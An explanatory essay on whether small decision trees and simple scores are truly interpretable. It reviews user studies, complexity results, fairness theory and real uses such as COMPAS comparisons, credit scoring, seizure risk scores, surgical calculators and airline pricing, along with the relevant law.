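Sceptics of small models argue that counting a tree's leaves doesn't measure how well people understand it, since a statistician and a new loan officer may understand the same tree differently. Using a solver to remove leaves may therefore not help anybody. What people need to understand also depends on their role. An applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, while a loan officer needs to notice when the tree is wrong about somebody.

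A tree can even hide a simple idea. In the earlier example where borrowers default exactly when their debts exceed their savings, an ordinary tree needs eight leaves to classify about 94% of them correctly. A manager could check all eight without realizing that the tree compares debts with savings. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that a tree breaks the boundary $y = x$ into so many if-then rules that a person learns no more from them than from the weights of a neural network. That is a fair description of a tree with several hundred leaves, but it seems too harsh for one with eight.

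*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) argues that researchers cannot measure interpretability directly. They can only change something about a model, such as the number of variables, and see whether people do better at a particular task.

### Reading a tree

Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision trees with lists of if-then rules and with decision tables, which have one row for each combination of conditions. They gave all three to business students who had never used any of them. The students classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. According to the summary in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016), decision tables did best on accuracy, speed and confidence combined. The bank could therefore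 make its tree easier to use, without changing its predictions, by printing it as a four-row table.

Piltaver and colleagues studied what makes one decision tree harder to read than another. They wrote 98 questions about trees that had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as birds and fish. The 69 respondents were computing students, data-mining experts and other IT specialists, and 52 of them answered every question.

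| Task | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Pick out which facts would have to change to put it in another class | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
| Check a statement against the tree | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Find an unusual property of a class | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

Experts found the unusual property 89% of the time and students 64%, although both groups read the same trees. This supports the sceptics, since the reader's training made a large difference on the hardest task.

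People's speed depended most on how far down the tree they had to look. When they classified animals, a deeper answer took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons. The number of leaves had less effect, and hardly any when the answer was near the top. But when respondents rated whole trees, the average rating correlated more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with depth (0.57). The number of leaves is therefore a reasonable guide to how much work it takes an auditor to check the whole tree, but the length of the path matters more for a single applicant's case.

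Piltaver and colleagues suggest a measure that takes account of path length:

$$c = \sum_{l} w_l\, d_l,$$

where $d_l$ is the depth of leaf $l$ and $w_l$ is its weight, such as the share of cases that end there. Every borrower answers two questions in the four-leaf loan tree. In the three-leaf version without the job question, 700 of the 1,000 borrowers need only one, so the average falls to 1.3.

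Presentation mattered about as much as size. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 3 means "much more comprehensible", respondents preferred a tree with four leaves to one with ten by 1.92. They preferred a diagram to a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.31, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54.

These results show that people read smaller trees faster than larger ones. The respondents never saw a forest, so the study can't establish whether a small tree is easier to understand than a forest with an explanation. They also knew the animals well and had a lot of technical training, which a loan applicant may lack.

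### Using a model to make decisions

Reading a model is only useful to a loan officer if it improves her decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether it does in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. The regression used either two variables (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either shown or hidden. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all of the apartments, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

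In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what a model would predict for an apartment's price, then estimated the price themselves after seeing its prediction. Another 252 estimated prices without a model. Those who saw the weights of the two-variable model guessed its predictions best, but they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-variable model as a black box. On ordinary apartments, people would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's prediction.

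The last two apartments tested whether people could spot a mistake. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms the apartment had, so they valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. People who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

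The third experiment asked people for their own estimate before they saw the model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the final one and $m$ the prediction. Somebody who started at $1.0 million, saw a prediction of $1.4 million and settled on $1.2 million would score 0.5. There was again no significant difference between the clear two-variable model and the eight-variable black box. This time, though, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the mistakes.

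Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd apartments. In the fourth experiment, they showed half of the 800 participants a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again did worse than those who didn't, but the difference was no longer significant among participants who got the warning.

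The earlier hospital example assumed that doctors would catch 25 mistakes made by a readable tree but only three made by an ensemble. The readable model had no such advantage in any of these four experiments, and it had a disadvantage in three. But the participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and the models were regressions. The researchers say that decision trees and expert users still need to be tested. A loan officer who uses the same four-leaf tree every day may stop being distracted by it.

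The readable model helped the researchers themselves, who knew which apartments it would get wrong because they had seen its large weight on bathrooms. A bank could likewise have someone study its tree before anyone relies on it, then warn loan officers about the kinds of borrowers it is likely to misclassify.

The experiments also give a reason to keep a transparent model small. In the first two, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices. But fewer variables may not help with every task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of variables affected people's ability to tell which of two models was more accurate.

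### Trees against black boxes

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared a decision tree directly with a random forest. They ran one study with 168 people who work in schools, using models that predict which students will fail. They ran another with 168 people from the property business, using models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000. Each person saw one readable model, either a tree or a linear regression, and one black box, with or without SHAP values.

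For each model, participants predicted its output for one student or house and named the variable that mattered most to the model overall. On average, they did about equally well with readable models and black boxes, but found the readable models more confusing. In both studies, they predicted the output best with a black box, the one without SHAP values in the school study and the one with them in the housing study.

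People with the decision tree did worst at naming the most important variable, often because they chose the one at the top. In the loan tree, the top question is the least important by one common measure, which adds up how much each question lowers the Gini index across all borrowers. The debt question, at the top, scores 0.034, compared with 0.036 for the missed payment question and 0.046 for the job question.

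The comparison favored the black boxes. Everyone received a general description of the model, including each variable's importance, so people with a black box already had the answer to the second task and little else to look at. Bell and colleagues admit that the wording of this task confused some participants, who named the variable that mattered most for the student or house they were shown rather than overall. Each person also answered only one question of each kind per model, and finding no significant difference does not prove that the models were equally easy to understand.

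Neither task required people to do what a small tree especially helps with, such as listing every route to approval or finding a faulty rule. Still, the study shows that people given a tree diagram don't necessarily understand the model better than people given a good summary of a forest.

### Facts that settle a prediction

Some computer scientists avoid the variation between readers by asking how hard it is for a computer to explain a model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses the idea of a *sufficient reason*, a set of facts about a case that guarantees the prediction whatever the other facts are. For our applicant, high debts and a missed payment are a sufficient reason for refusal, because the loan tree refuses anybody with both, however long they have held their job. Neither fact is enough alone, so the reason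 is also *irreducible*, meaning that no fact can be left out.

There can be more than one such reason. Suppose another borrower has high debts, a missed payment and a new job. The first two facts guarantee refusal. The last two also guarantee it, because the missed payment leads to refusal if debts are high, and the new job does if they are moderate.

For a single tree, a computer can check a proposed reason by looking at each leaf with the opposite prediction. The reason is sufficient if each path to such a leaf contradicts at least one of the fixed facts. To find an irreducible reason, the computer starts with all the facts and drops each one in turn unless the rest would no longer be sufficient. This is quick even for a large tree, but the result can depend on the order in which it tries them, and it may end up with four facts when a different set of two would do. Barceló and colleagues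 prove that finding the *smallest* sufficient reason is NP-hard even for one tree.

Finding the fewest facts that are enough to explain a decision is easier for a linear model. In the points score from the section on regression, a missed payment counts for 3 points, and high debts and a new job count for 2 each. If the bank refuses anyone with at least 5 points, the computer can explain a refusal by adding up the borrower's points, largest first, and stopping when the total reaches 5.

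Ensembles make almost all of this harder. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared one tree with an ensemble of trees that decides by vote. In the table, "hard" means that no known method is fast on every case.

| Task | One tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether certain facts guarantee the prediction | Fast | Hard |
| Find the fewest facts to change to reverse the prediction | Fast | Hard |
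| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Believed to be harder still |
| Calculate SHAP values for the final yes-or-no decision | Fast | Hard |

The fast SHAP method for forests is consistent with the last row. It explains the share of trees that vote for default. Because that share is an average, the computer can calculate the SHAP values for each tree separately and average them. This doesn't work for the final decision, because whether one tree's vote changes the result depends on the other votes.

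The same dependence between trees makes it hard to check a sufficient reason. To prove that high debts and a missed payment always lead to refusal, the computer has to show that no combination of the other facts produces a majority for approval. One way is to check every combination of leaves, taking one from each tree. With $k$ trees of $m$ leaves each, there are $m^k$ combinations.

The small forests described earlier, with three trees of at most four leaves, have at most 64 combinations of leaves. Cutting each of the bank's 500 trees down to four leaves would still leave about $10^{301}$. Bassan and colleagues prove that, in general, fixing the number of trees makes every task in the table tractable except finding the smallest sufficient reason. Finding an irreducible reason also becomes tractable. Making the trees smaller does not remove the difficulty. Limiting the number of models helps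 much less with linear models, since combining even two can make the tasks hard.

These results describe the worst case. Researchers have translated forests into logic problems for general solvers, which may be able to handle some forests. The results also provide little evidence about how well people understand trees. By this standard, a tree with 10,000 leaves is easy to explain because a computer can go through them in an instant. Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability. Their theory supports choosing a single tree over a large ensemble when the bank wants a computer to produce guaranteed reasons, but it does not directly support choosing small trees over large ones.

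### Conditions that a path doesn't need

People often treat the path through a tree as the reason for its prediction. The path is always a sufficient reason, but it may include irrelevant conditions. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives a textbook example of a tree that predicts whether somebody will read an online post.

| Length | Thread | Author | Prediction |
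|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | – | Skips |
| Short | New | – | Reads |
| Short | Follow-up | Known | Reads |
| Short | Follow-up | Unknown | Skips |

The path for a short follow-up by a known author has three conditions, but the follow-up condition is unnecessary because the person would also read a short post by a known author in a new thread. The post's short length rules out one of the two leaves that predict "skips", and the known author rules out the other.

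A better search can't always keep irrelevant conditions out of a tree's paths. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has a missed payment or a new job. Any tree for this rule has to test one of them first. If it starts with missed payments, a borrower with a new job and a clean record reaches a leaf whose path is "no missed payment, new job". A letter that copied the path would list her clean record as a reason for refusing her. If the bank refused people for any one of ten warning signs, some borrowers would have a path with ten conditions, nine of them irrelevant.

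Izza and colleagues prove that even the smallest possible tree can have arbitrarily many unnecessary conditions for each one that matters. They find such conditions in trees from several learning programs, in published examples, and in optimal sparse trees. They conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations.

That conclusion is too strong for very small trees such as the loan tree, where none of the four paths has an unnecessary condition. Unnecessary conditions are also easy to remove. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) describes a test for them whose running time grows at most with the square of the tree's size, and Izza and colleagues report that removing them takes negligible time in practice. The bank would then be using a separate program to explain its tree, which it had hoped to avoid, but the shortened reason, unlike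 SHAP values for a forest, is guaranteed to always lead to the same decision.

### Whether simplicity is unfair

A tree that everybody understands may still treat people unfairly. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that under certain assumptions, simplifying a rule reduces both accuracy and equity. Many supporters of readable models expect simple rules to be fairer, because people can inspect them for bias.

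They consider an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group D. Each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features $x$ and a true quality $f(x)$, such as the chance of repaying a loan. Two applicants with the same features have the same quality, whichever group they belong to. Group D is disadvantaged because fewer of its members have the features that go with high quality. Formally, whenever $f(x) > f(x')$,

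$$\frac{\mu(x, A)}{\mu(x, D)} > \frac{\mu(x', A)}{\mu(x', D)},$$

where $\mu(x, A)$ is the share of the population that belongs to group A and has features $x$. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume that different sets of applicants never have the same average quality by coincidence.

A simple rule sorts applicants into cells. Each cell fixes some features and ignores the rest, as a leaf of a tree does, and everyone in it gets the cell's average quality as a score. At least one cell must contain applicants of different quality, because otherwise the rule simplifies nothing. The bank approves cells from the highest score down until it runs out of money. *Efficiency* is the average quality of approved applicants, and *equity* is the share of them in group D.

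The theorem shows that for every simple rule, there is another rule that is at least as efficient and equitable however many people the bank approves, and strictly better on both for some number of approvals. It also shows that if a simple rule ignores group membership, the bank can raise efficiency by using group membership, but this lowers equity.

Suppose a leaf contains 200 loan applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group D, and the bank can lend to 90 of them. The tree doesn't use savings as a variable. Sixty applicants in group A have savings, compared with 30 in group D. Applicants with savings repay 90% of the time, and those without repay 60% of the time.

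| How the bank chooses 90 people | Repayment rate | Share from group D |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the leaf | 73.5% | 50% |
| Group D applicants with savings first, then at random | 77.1% | 61% |
| Group A applicants only | 78.0% | 0% |
| Everyone with savings | 90.0% | 33% |

The second row improves on the first in both respects, as the theorem implies. The proof works in much the same way, by finding a cell that contains people from group D who are better than the cell's average, or people from group A who are worse, and separating those people from the rest.

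The third row shows the harmful incentive. If the bank knew who had savings, it would gain nothing from knowing an applicant's group. When it doesn't know, it can use group membership as a clue to who has savings, because the average repayment rate is 78% in group A and 69% in group D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws took effect, perhaps because employers used race to guess what they could no longer ask.

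The fourth row shows a limit on how the theorem applies to choosing between trees and forests. A forest that used savings would probably approve everyone who had them, which would greatly increase repayment but reduce group D's share from 50% to 33%. The theorem guarantees that some more complicated rule is better in both respects, not that the most accurate one is. The better rule in the second row also treats the groups differently, which the law may forbid. The theorem measures equity only by who gets approved, and it assumes that the bank knows everybody's true quality.

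Supporters of small trees can reply that a solver can account for fairness while it searches. The limit described earlier, which keeps the approval rates of two groups within five percentage points, would rule out the third row and so protect group D from the harmful incentive. The theorem would still hold, because the tree can't separate the members of group D who have savings from those who don't. The limit would also rule out the second row, where the bank approves about 55% of group D and 35% of group A.

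An analyst could instead adjust the variables before building the tree, so that they carry less information about group membership. The tree might then be harder to read. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) warns that thresholds on transformed variables may mean little to the people who use them. A loan officer can explain a 40% limit on debt payments to an applicant, but would struggle to explain a limit of 0.3 on an adjusted debt score.

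## Small models in courts, lending and hospitals

In studies of real defendants, borrowers and patients, simple models have usually predicted about as well as complex or secret ones. But many of these simple models are point scores or additive models, and one well-known tree calculator may use trees too big to check in full.

### Three rules against COMPAS

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, a program that finds the best *rule list* and proves that it is optimal. A rule list is a one-sided decision tree in which each question leads either to a prediction or to the next question. They tested CORELS on data from 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. Within two years, 46% of them faced a new criminal charge.

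Each rule had to prevent more than 31 mistakes among about 6,200 training cases to earn its place. In seven of ten cross-validation runs, the best list was this one or something very similar:

1. For a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. For anyone else aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
3. For anyone else with more than three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
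4. For everybody else, predict no new charge.

In the other three runs, the list had an extra rule for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offenses. The table compares the lists with COMPAS, where a medium or high score counts as a prediction of a new charge.

| Method | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|
| CORELS rule lists | 66.5% |
| COMPAS | 66.0% |
| Predict no new charge for anyone | 54% |

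The half-point difference between CORELS and COMPAS is much smaller than the variation between runs. Random forests, CART and six other methods were not significantly more or less accurate. Angelino and colleagues ran most of them with default settings, so tuning might have helped a little.

When restricted to age and prior offenses, CORELS produced an even shorter list. That list predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offenses, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. It was the same in all ten runs and again about as accurate as COMPAS. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) similarly found that a linear model using the same two features was nearly equivalent in accuracy to COMPAS, which has 137.

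### What equal accuracy leaves open

These results show that, at this cutoff and in this county, COMPAS's long questionnaire and secret formula added no detectable accuracy beyond age, sex and prior offenses. They don't show that the rules are good enough for a judge to rely on, since the rules misclassified 335 of every 1,000 people and COMPAS misclassified 340.

Both models wrongly predicted new charges more often for Black defendants than for white ones, so their equal accuracy does not make them fair. The rule list shows a likely reason. It uses age and prior offenses, and Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found that a model based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. People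 can at least argue about whether a court should count youth against a defendant if they know the model does.

Accuracy can also hide differences in how well models rank people by risk. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) studied a sample of defendants in Broward County, only 11% of whom were arrested again for violent crime. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, but a model that predicted no arrests would have been too. In data from a southwestern state, where 9% of people returned to prison, they gave a logistic regression ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. Its accuracy barely changed, but its ranking improved. The half of the group it rated riskiest included 80% of those who returned to prison, compared with 74% for the tool the state already used. A probation office that can closely supervise only half its cases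 would benefit from that difference. A short rule list is poorly suited to such a task because it puts everyone into a few groups.

In *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) compared how well interpretable and conventional models rank people by risk. They used 1,956 records from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky to predict six kinds of crime within six months and within two years. In both places, the best interpretable model had an AUC within 2.6 points of the best conventional method, and usually much closer. In Kentucky, XGBoost had the highest AUC for every prediction, 0.4 to 1.5 points above the best interpretable model.

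The best readable models in Broward County were usually additive, and CART did worst on every task there. Wang and colleagues also used RiskSLIM, the program that optimizes whole-number scores, which gave this model for Broward County:

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 31 or younger at the current charge | 1 |
| Four or more earlier misdemeanor charges | 1 |
| Any charge in the past three years | 1 |

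A total of 0, 1, 2 or 3 points means a risk of 12%, 27%, 50% or 73%. The Kentucky version counts only prior arrests, adding one point at two arrests, another at three and another at five. RiskSLIM was less accurate than the other readable models in Kentucky, so a court there would lose some accuracy by using a model that fits on an index card.

Models also did worse when Wang and colleagues trained them in one place and tested them in the other. They recommend building a model from local data and updating it, which may matter more than the choice between a readable model and a black box. Catalonia's prison tool, RisCanvi, is an example. Singh and Castillo report that their optimized scores were significantly more accurate than the version in use, a logistic regression on 43 facts. But they had 17 times as much training data as that version, which had less because prison staff found it too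 slow to work out by hand who had reoffended, so some or all of the gain may come from the extra data.

A secret formula makes mistakes in individual scores harder to find. Rudin, Wang and Coker identified many people with long criminal histories and low COMPAS scores, but could not tell whether the cause was a typing error, a calculation error or the formula itself. Such errors also occur with published formulas. The same researchers mention a case in which an error with a transparent score led to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail. Publishing a formula lets people recalculate a score, but an error can still go unnoticed if nobody does.

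### The FICO challenge

FICO supplied 23 facts about each borrower for its 2018 contest on explaining credit decisions. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes the entry from Rudin's group. The group expected a readable model to do well because each fact had a clear meaning.

The entry was a two-layer additive model. The first layer combines each group of related facts, such as those about late payments, into a risk score, and the second combines those scores into a probability of default. The model also constrains the direction in which each fact can change the predicted risk, so an extra late payment can't make a borrower look safer. This helps when a lender has to defend a refusal.

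*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) gives an AUC of around 0.80 for the model and above 0.74 for the other baseline methods. This fits Rudin's report that black boxes were no more accurate in the contest. The paper also argues that a competing model made of if-then rules was unlikely to rank applicants well, which matters if a lender sets interest rates by risk.

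The FICO data therefore give clearer support for readable models in general than for small trees. Rudin's group thought rules were a poor fit for data with so many numerical features. A tree might still be adequate for a simple yes-or-no decision, since the pruned tree with about 16 leaves described earlier matched a small forest on the same data.

### Seizures and emergency surgery

Most seizures in intensive care cause no convulsions, so doctors need an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to detect them. Continuous recording is expensive. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* notes that in hospitals with few machines, monitoring some patients for a long time may leave no machines for others.

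The 2HELPS2B seizure score from Rudin's team takes its name from its six items.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| A pattern that repeats more than **2** times a second (**H**ertz) | 1 |
| Isolated **e**pileptic-type discharges | 1 |
| Certain repeating patterns, such as **l**ateralized (one-sided) ones | 1 |
| Extra activity on top of a pattern, called "**p**lus" features | 1 |
| Earlier **s**eizures | 1 |
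| **B**rief bursts of rhythmic discharges | **2** |

The risk of a seizure is $1/(1+e^{3-\text{score}})$, which gives 5% for a score of 0, 12% for 1, 27% for 2 and 50% for 3. The score is simulatable because anyone who can add can total the points at the bedside, but a doctor still needs training to recognize the patterns in an EEG, and the score is decomposable only for someone with that training.

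*Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* cites several studies that validated the score in patients with critical illness or acute brain injury. The score's main use is to decide how long to monitor a patient. Its developers suggested that about an hour is enough for patients who score 0, and that those who score 2 or more need at least a day. If a hospital normally recorded everyone for 24 hours, following this suggestion would free a machine for about 23 hours for each patient who scores 0.

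It is less clear whether 2HELPS2B improves patients' health. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss trial of 364 patients that compared 30 to 48 hours of continuous recording with two 20-minute recordings. Continuous recording detected more seizures, but about the same number of patients in each group had died after six months. This result makes shorter monitoring seem less dangerous, though the trial was small and did not test 2HELPS2B. The result also means that finding more seizures is not enough to show that a score saves lives.

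Researchers have begun to apply the score to other questions. *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* examines whether the score is related to waking after sedation and to death in hospital. Because a simple score can easily be used for purposes it was not built for, each new use needs its own validation.

POTTER, a calculator for the risks of emergency surgery, uses optimal decision trees. Bertsimas, Dunn and a group of surgeons published it in 2018, after training them on the records of 382,960 American patients. A surgeon answers four to 11 questions on a phone, depending on the answers given, and gets the patient's risk of death or of complications.

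A surgeon can manage 11 questions for one patient. But a tree of yes-or-no questions with a depth of 11 can have up to 2,048 leaves, and POTTER uses separate trees for different outcomes. That could be far too many leaves for a surgeon to check in full. The term "optimal tree" describes how a model is built and does not guarantee that the model is small.

In 2021 researchers tested the POTTER calculator on patients from a later year, and it still ranked their risk of death well. Those patients came from the same national registry as the training data, so the test shows that POTTER kept working over time but is weaker evidence that it would work at hospitals that treat different patients or record their data differently.

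### Trees that recommend actions

Each leaf of an *action tree* holds a recommended decision, such as a price or a treatment, instead of a prediction. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026) used such trees to set an airline's prices for seat upgrades.

The data record only what each customer did at the price the airline offered. Airlines also tend to charge more when they expect high demand, so a naive model might predict that raising prices increases sales. Drissi and colleagues use XGBoost to estimate the chance that each customer would buy at each possible price, then correct that estimate with a second XGBoost model of how likely the airline was to offer that price. The combined estimate is sound if either model is right, provided that no unrecorded fact influenced both the price and the purchase.

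A mixed-integer program then looks for the tree $\tau$ that earns the most expected revenue,

$$\max_\tau \sum_i \tau(x_i)\,\hat f\bigl(x_i,\tau(x_i)\bigr),$$

where $\tau(x_i)$ is the price that the tree sets for booking $i$ and $\hat f$ is the estimated chance of a sale at that price. Suppose 1,000 bookings reach one leaf. If 100 customers would buy an upgrade at $100 and 80 would buy at $150, the leaf should charge $150, because revenue rises from $10,000 to $12,000. The program can also enforce rules that connect the leaves, such as a limit on how often prices rise.

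The airline tried the trees in 12 markets for 17 weeks. Drissi and colleagues compared the results with a mix of similar markets, weighted to match the 12 markets' revenue before the trial. Upgrade revenue per booking was 6.9% higher with the trees. The gain was 0.5% in the first six weeks and 8.9% after that, as weekly retraining gave the models more prices to learn from.

Revenue per upgrade rose by 16.4% but revenue per booking rose by only 6.9%, so the share of customers who bought upgrades must have fallen by about 8%. The reported fall of 0.6% is therefore probably in percentage points.

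The trial compared the trees with the airline's old, mostly fixed prices, so it shows that better pricing raised revenue, but not how much more the airline could have earned by letting a black box price each booking. The trees were also not very small, since the airline allowed up to 50 rules per market. An analyst can read every price and its conditions, but the trees don't show why $150 is better than $100, because that comes from the XGBoost estimates.

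The airline had little choice but to use readable rules, because the industry system where it publishes its fares accepts only conditions on a short list of facts, such as the route and the number of days before departure.

### Whether the law requires a readable model

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific main reasons for the decision. Telling her that her score was too low is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender used, but the lender does not have to explain how each one counted against her.

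The bank could meet this duty with the four-leaf tree by listing our applicant's high debts and missed payment. If it used the forest, it could send the same two reasons, based on their SHAP values of 24 and 18 points. The law permits both, but with the forest the bank may have to defend its explanation method as well as its model, because a method that picked the wrong factors would produce an inaccurate letter.

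American courts have required less transparency in criminal sentencing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a defendant's claim that the use of his COMPAS risk score violated his right to due process, even though he could not see how COMPAS weighed its inputs. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and barred judges from relying on it alone.

The European Union's Court of Justice ruled on automated credit checks in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of such a check. The court held that EU data protection law entitles people to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach a result from their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. It suggested that a company could show how different personal data would have changed the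 result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which can also be produced for a forest. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those used for recidivism assessment, as Singh and Castillo note, and for credit scoring of individuals. Developers must make these systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output, and must allow for human oversight. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as these until December 2, 2027 at the latest.

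These laws require reasons, explanations or oversight, but none requires an interpretable model. A black box with a good enough explanation may satisfy them, though a small tree makes it easier to prove that the stated reason actually produced the decision.

### Why organizations still buy complex models

One reason is commercial: a company would find it hard to sell three rules that any court could copy. Rudin, Wang and Coker acknowledge that COMPAS took years of research and that companies need some protection for such an investment. But they reply that academics are willing to build models for courts without charge, so courts don't need secrecy to encourage development. Free academic work covers the cost of developing a model, but a court also needs someone to maintain it, train staff and answer questions when it fails.

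Buyers may also want more than a prediction. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues point out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that COMPAS collects many facts about problems that can change, such as drug use, and that few of these affect its risk score. Probation officers can use such facts to choose treatment and to see whether a person is improving. Age and past crimes may predict an arrest just as well, but treatment can't change them. This is a good reason to ask the extra questions, though not to keep the formula secret.

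Angelino and colleagues suggest that organizations that use COMPAS assumed a transparent model would be less accurate. A court can test that assumption by using CORELS to find the best rule list for its own records, usually within minutes. A large lender might run a similar test and still choose the ensemble, since even a one-point gain, like XGBoost's in Kentucky, can be worth a lot of money across millions of loans.
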